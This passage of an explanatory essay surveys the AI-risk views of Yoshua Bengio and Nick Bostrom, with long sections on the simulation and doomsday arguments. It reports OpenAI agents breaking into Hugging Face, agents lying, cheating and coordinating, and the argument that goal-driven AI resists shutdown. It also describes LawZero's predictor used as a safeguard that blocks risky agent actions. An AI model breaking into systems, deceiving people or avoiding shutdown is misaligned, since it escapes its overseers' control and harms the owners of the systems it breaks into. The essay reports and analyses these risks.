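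Bengio was right about the lone genius, but companies now keep far more to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. On 5 December the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so other researchers know there has been a breakthrough but not what it is. Still, two companies reached it separately, which fits Bengio's view that nobody stays ahead alone for long.

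A trained model is also easier to keep secret than an idea. Google was developing language models very similar to ChatGPT before its release, and the ideas behind them were widely known, but most people couldn't find out how well such models worked. According to ACM ByteCast, ChatGPT surprised even Geoffrey Hinton, who was working at Google.

Bengio has become less sure that openness is good. Before 2023 he had never considered that some knowledge might be too dangerous to share. By 2024 he was asking whether anyone should publish the code of a human-level AI, a question he called painful. He compared the code to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, which he thought nobody should publish.

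### How he changed his mind

Bengio described his change of mind in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now estimated with 90% confidence that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

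Bengio had told Fridman that researchers should hold on to a strong intuition until evidence contradicts it. This is close to what he did, but he says evidence was not the only factor. He had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019, a year after both men's interviews. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He went on "looking the other way" because his work was part of how he saw himself, and it was painful to think that it might do great harm.

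Bengio's account partly confirms Russell's charge that AI researchers believed what they wanted to believe. But he also had doubts because the systems were weak and it was hard to design safeguards for machines that nobody knew how to build. He warned that his thinking was probably still biased. A manuscript by Russell had less effect on him than a few weeks with a chatbot, which is striking because he was as well placed as anyone to follow the argument.

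In his 2025 talk, Bengio gave a more personal reason. He had begun to fear that his children and young grandson might not have a life in 10 or 20 years, and he said he changed course out of love, not fear.

### What he did next

Bengio signed the same 2023 pause letter as Russell. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published that May, he argued that the most likely danger was an AI pursuing goals of its own. He then testified before the US Senate and led the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries had commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report summarises the science for policymakers, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does with climate science. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control.

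Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025. In September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026).

LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which predicts what will happen but has no goals. He compares today's models to actors, because developers train them to imitate and then to please people. In *Introducing LawZero* he proposes training something more like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

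The method starts with the training data. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", LawZero would record as fact only that the applicant said so. The system would estimate the probability that the applicant really agrees. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument that such a system can be safe. The system's training rewards accuracy and ignores the effects of its predictions on the world, so it should have no reason to mislead people to bring about a particular outcome.

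Such a predictor could help restrain a more dangerous AI. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the probability that the patch will cause serious harm, and a safeguard blocks it if the probability is too high. The predictor must be about as capable as the agent, or it will miss harms that the agent can foresee. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one of several layers of protection. Critics doubt that the theory will work in practice, and fear that LawZero can't keep up with much richer companies.

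The design also shows how Bengio's research aims have changed. He still wants machines that explain the causes of things, as in 2018, but he no longer wants the predictor to learn by acting on the world. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, he attributes recent misbehaviour partly to trial-and-error training. Like Russell, he thinks that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. He adds that today's models have learned from vast amounts of writing by people who wanted to survive and control their circumstances.

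### His view now, and the sceptics' reply

Bengio gave several public warnings that month, after OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an article for Time, he called recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. He told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and asked for licensing and compulsory liability insurance for the most advanced AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

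In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that nobody knows the probability of extinction, and that this is a reason for caution when the harm could be so severe. He has not replaced his earlier "very unlikely" with a high probability.

Some leading researchers still hold something like Bengio's earlier opinion, including LeCun, a friend with whom he has debated the subject many times. A common argument is that if many people have powerful AI, the well-behaved systems will outnumber and defeat the dangerous ones. Bengio replies that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and that a biological weapon could spread long before anyone found a cure.

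Some sceptics also make a statistical argument, which assumes that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster at least ten times less likely. If so, an AI disaster that killed at least eight million people would have at most a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion. This may be a fair way to think about accidents, but Bengio is more worried about an AI that intends to get rid of people, which would have no reason to stop at eight million deaths.

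The events of 2026 have disproved his claim that an AI getting loose was implausible, but they have not shown that extinction is likely, since breaking into a company's computers is very far from destroying humanity. Bengio grants that extinction is the extreme case. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that an AI that merely shut down a banking system would still be "very, very serious".

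## What did Nick Bostrom say about simulation and superintelligence?

Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spent most of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview on simulation rather than superintelligence. He thought any civilisation able to simulate a world like ours would probably have built a superintelligence first.

### The simulation argument

The simulation hypothesis is that we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom means this literally: an advanced civilisation built a computer, and everything we see, think and feel results from a program running on it. His simulation argument is more cautious. It concludes that at least one of three statements is true, without settling which:

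- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before reaching technological maturity, when they would have nearly every useful technology that is physically possible.
- Almost all mature civilisations lose interest in running simulations of people like their ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument starts from the computing power a mature civilisation would have. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that reproducing the thoughts and experiences of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so the task would take at most about a millionth of its power for one second. The simulators could leave out most of the physical world, such as the inside of the Earth, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone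 looked. Bostrom pointed out to Fridman that even a three-pound human brain produces dreams that seem real to the dreamer.

Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, i the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and n the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as an original history, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

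p × i × n / (p × i × n + 1)

where the 1 stands for a civilisation's own original history. Suppose that only 1% of civilisations reach maturity and only 1% of those are interested, but that each interested one runs a million simulations. Then p × i × n is 100, and 100 out of every 101 people live in simulations. Since n could be vastly more than a million, the fraction is close to 1 unless p or i is almost zero.

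Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A patch for the simulation argument*, corrected a mathematical flaw in this reasoning, which overlooks that civilisations may differ greatly in size. Suppose 99 civilisations out of 100 each have 100 billion people before maturity and then run 1,000 simulations. The last one never matures, but lasts so long that a billion billion people live in it. The formula gives 99.9% as the share of people who are simulated, when the true figure is about 1%. One of their two repairs assumes that the period before maturity does not vary so much in length. The other uses what people know about their own position in history.

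The argument also depends on the premise that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Bostrom was confident of this for a program that copied a human brain neuron by neuron. He was less sure how much a programmer could simplify the copy and still have it be conscious.

### Why would it be us?

Even if most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, it takes a further step to conclude that we probably do, and Fridman thought Bostrom's conversation with Joe Rogan had got stuck there. For this step, Bostrom relies on what he calls the bland principle of indifference. If nothing tells you which of two groups you belong to, your confidence that you are in one should match its share of the total. If there are ten times as many simulated people as original ones, you are ten times as likely to be simulated as original.

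In his 2003 paper, Bostrom illustrates this principle with a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 90% of people carry it, you should be 90% confident that you do too. He also imagines everyone betting on whether they are simulated. If most people are simulated and everyone follows the principle, most people win.

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, tests the principle on an artificial category. He imagines a rational woman who knows that over 90% of humanlike beings are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, which probably no other human has done. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had this experience or a simulated being who has not. Since hardly anyone has had it, nearly all simulated beings are sumans, and sumans make up over 85% of humanlike beings.

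The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. Under the principle, she should be over 90% confident that she is simulated and over 85% confident that she is a suman. But a simulated suman has not had the experience, so she would have to be at least 75% sure that the evening she remembers never happened. Weatherson argued that no purely formal rule could exclude "suman" from the principle without also excluding "simulated".

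Bostrom (2005) answered this and Weatherson's other objections in *The simulation argument*. Words like "suman" resemble the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word that makes absurd predictions look as well supported as sensible ones. Goodman's puzzle affects all reasoning from experience, so it is hard to hold it against Bostrom in particular.

Weatherson's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. Some philosophers think that a person who sees a real dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who sees a simulated one, even if neither could tell the difference. If so, real people have evidence that they are real, and the principle doesn't apply to them. Thomas's *Simulation expectation* offers only a tentative answer. Weatherson concluded only that someone who knows that most humanlike beings are simulated may still reasonably believe that she is human.

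In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the limits of computers but doubts our evidence that we have physical bodies. Weatherson is less troubled by this. He notes that if we are simulated, simulated people probably outnumber humans by even more than we would otherwise think.

Adlam (2024) raises a more radical objection in *Against Self-Location*. She argues that when you know all the physical facts and are unsure only which of several identical observers you are, no degree of confidence is more rational than another. In everyday cases a physical process settles the answer, as inheritance determines a person's DNA sequence. But no process places a person in one of two identical bodies, so there is nothing for the probability to describe. On her view, bets like Bostrom's show only what the bettors want. Someone who wants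 as many people as possible to win will bet as he recommends, but a rational person need not have that goal.

Bostrom accepts that the principle fails when something about you affects how likely it is that you are simulated. He told Fridman that Elon Musk has an extra reason to wonder whether he is simulated, because simulators might take a special interest in unusual lives. The effect may be small. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single person would have to be about 100 billion times as common as simulations of all human history before they contained most simulated people.

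### Which of the three is true?

Bostrom declined to say which of his three statements was most likely. In 2003 he had recommended roughly equal confidence in each, but he told Fridman that equal odds were not necessarily the best supported. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom put the chance that we are simulated at about 20% in 2005, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has more recently suggested about 25%.

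The closer humanity gets to technological maturity, the less likely it should be that almost all civilisations die out before reaching it. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one. Thomas warns against assuming that discovering many simulations would make it more likely that we are in one.

Fridman found it hard to believe that every civilisation destroys itself or loses interest in running simulations, so he was inclined to think we are simulated. Bostrom replied that we understand very little about what a mature civilisation would want. People now earn money and go to restaurants partly to feel pleasure. A civilisation that could choose its mental states directly might drop many of these activities, and it might discover strong reasons for or against running simulations that we are too limited to see.

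Harris proposes self-preservation as one such reason. A simulation inside a simulation also uses the power of the computer at the bottom level, which Bostrom calls "basement reality". Simulators who can't be sure they are at that level might overload the computer, or alarm the people running it into switching them off. Harris concludes that mature civilisations will probably avoid creating simulated people. This fear would have to restrain almost everyone, however, because one reckless group with a tiny share of a civilisation's resources could run millions of simulations. Harris answers that civilisations advanced enough to do this will have survived partly by taking such dangers seriously.

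Some physicists have tried to rule out the simulation hypothesis. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that reality contains truths no algorithm can reproduce, so no computer could simulate it. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that unprovable statements limit what we can know but don't limit what the universe can compute. In any case, Bostrom's simulators would only need to simulate enough of a universe to convince its inhabitants.

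Bostrom linked the simulation argument to AI. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, but it would not help explain why civilisations fail to reach maturity, because the machine could reach maturity in our place. It might then run ancestor simulations, or it might have less interest in them than we would. So believing that AI will probably destroy us is not, by itself, a reason to think we are less likely to be in a simulation.

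### The doomsday argument

Fridman also asked about the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter discovered and the philosopher John Leslie developed. According to the argument, humanity is more likely to die out soon than ordinary evidence suggests.

Bostrom explained the doomsday argument with two urns that look the same. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, the other balls numbered 1 to a million. You pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing it is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you have almost certainly picked the small urn.

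Bostrom considered only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. He supposed a fairly optimistic person who gives the smaller total a 5% chance. About 100 billion people have been born so far. In the doomsday argument, you reason about your place in the birth order as if it were the number on a randomly drawn ball.

| People who will ever live | Probability beforehand | Chance of your exact birth rank | The two multiplied | Probability afterwards |
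|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 1 in 200 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 98.1% |
| 200 trillion | 95% | 1 in 200 trillion | 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.9% |

Each figure in the last column is one product divided by the sum of the two. Your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely if the total is the smaller one, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%.

Bostrom called the doomsday argument inconclusive. He said most people think it is wrong but disagree about where the mistake is. It rests on what he calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who will ever live. This is odd when you already know roughly how many people were born before you, but Bostrom thought cosmologists need something similar. In a big enough universe, some observers will measure any physical constant wrongly or hallucinate the result, so our own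 measurements support a theory only if we can assume we are fairly typical.

Bostrom said the simulation argument assumes less than the doomsday argument, because the bland principle applies only when you have no information about which group you are in. Someone alive in 2020 knows that she was not born in the distant future but, if he is right, does not know whether she is simulated. One can therefore reject the doomsday argument and keep the simulation argument, though Adlam's objection, if it succeeds, undermines even the weaker principle.

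### What a superintelligence could do

Fridman asked whether a superintelligence would need a physical body to be dangerous. Bostrom said it would not, and that being able to type text on a screen would be "ample" to affect the world. In 2026, OpenAI agents without physical bodies broke into Hugging Face.

Fridman then asked how such a system could threaten humanity's existence. Bostrom wanted to emphasise the benefits first, so they discussed those and never returned to the question. A listener who didn't already know Bostrom's book would have learned that superintelligence might be an existential risk, but very little about how it could threaten humanity.

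Bostrom thought it very unlikely that AI would hit a ceiling at or near human ability. Physics allows computers perhaps a million times faster than the brain, so a machine could be far superior through speed alone. He admitted that the case for machines that think better as well as faster was less conclusive, but people already differ in how well they think. An ordinary person might have taken millions of years to discover general relativity, or never managed it, rather than taking 20% longer than Einstein.

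Bostrom thought an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, was fairly likely at some point, roughly when machines match human abilities. He suspected that he considered it more likely than the average AI researcher did. He didn't know whether it would take a night or a few years, or how fast progress would have to be to count as an explosion. This makes the prediction hard to test, since people could disagree about whether a few years of very fast progress qualified.

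The AI systems Bostrom described in 2020 were superhuman in one area, such as chess or searching for text, and had almost no ability elsewhere. He agreed with Fridman that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, seemed more intelligent than the older chess computer Deep Blue because it could learn new games. Language models can now do a much wider range of tasks than any system he described.

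Fridman said that creating something able to outsmart us felt like losing control. Bostrom answered that this did not necessarily follow, because researchers were working on ways to keep more capable machines serving human values. His answer was more hopeful than Russell's, but he gave no method. Fridman then explained that he had meant losing our place as the smartest beings on Earth. Bostrom thought people would get used to that, since the scientific community already knows far more than any one person in it.

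### The benefits, and more than one idea of a good life

Bostrom said that in *Superintelligence* he had concentrated on what could go wrong because few people were thinking about what would happen if AI succeeded. By 2020 several research groups were working on alignment, and he wanted to bring "the upside" back into the discussion. Fridman agreed and said people talked far more about the dangers than the benefits. Bostrom replied, "Possibly, yeah. It's hard to measure."

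Bostrom expected AGI to help in almost every field that uses human intelligence, but not to automatically resolve conflicts between people. He said greater wealth might settle some political disputes, while others would still require people to cooperate.

When Fridman asked Bostrom to describe a utopia, he recommended trying to satisfy many value systems at once. With vastly more resources, people might get 98% of what is best by several standards, instead of choosing one standard and sacrificing the rest. They would then have a hard argument about who gets only 97%. Bostrom did not want a future with enormous pleasure but no beauty or achievement.

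Earlier, Fridman and Bostrom had discussed the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse it, and concluded that they value more than experience. Bostrom suspected that many of them would refuse because they prefer the life they know. If someone told you that your life so far had been a dream and that you were really a peanut farmer in Peru, you might choose to stay in the dream, though Fridman said he would be quite willing to become the farmer.

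The advice to satisfy everyone, though attractive, depends on someone sharing the new wealth. Bostrom's own point about political conflict suggests that this might not happen. He also granted that some values are exact opposites, which no amount of wealth can reconcile.

### From utopia to timing

Bostrom returned to these questions in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what would give life meaning if technology solved most practical problems. Oxford closed his institute the same year. In a working paper that Longterm Wiki lists as *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he proposes opening investment in AGI to people around the world.

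Bostrom's most controversial recent work, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and he assumes superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Delay gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years with it if all goes well. If the chance that it kills everyone immediately is p, launching it gives them an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below about 97%. Launching is therefore worthwhile in this model even at very high risk, but Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. His later models give extra years less value when people already have many, and allow for safety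 improving over time. With many of the settings he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

These calculations include only the interests of people who already exist, so they leave out most of what makes a risk existential. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he warned that other factors were also important, and that he had put off an analysis of how to minimise existential risk and might never finish it. One reader feared that people would quote the paper in favour of speeding up AI, and Bostrom replied that this was not the stance he would "all-things-considered endorse".

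In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most, but he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Other researchers want a much longer delay than Bostrom's brief pause. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
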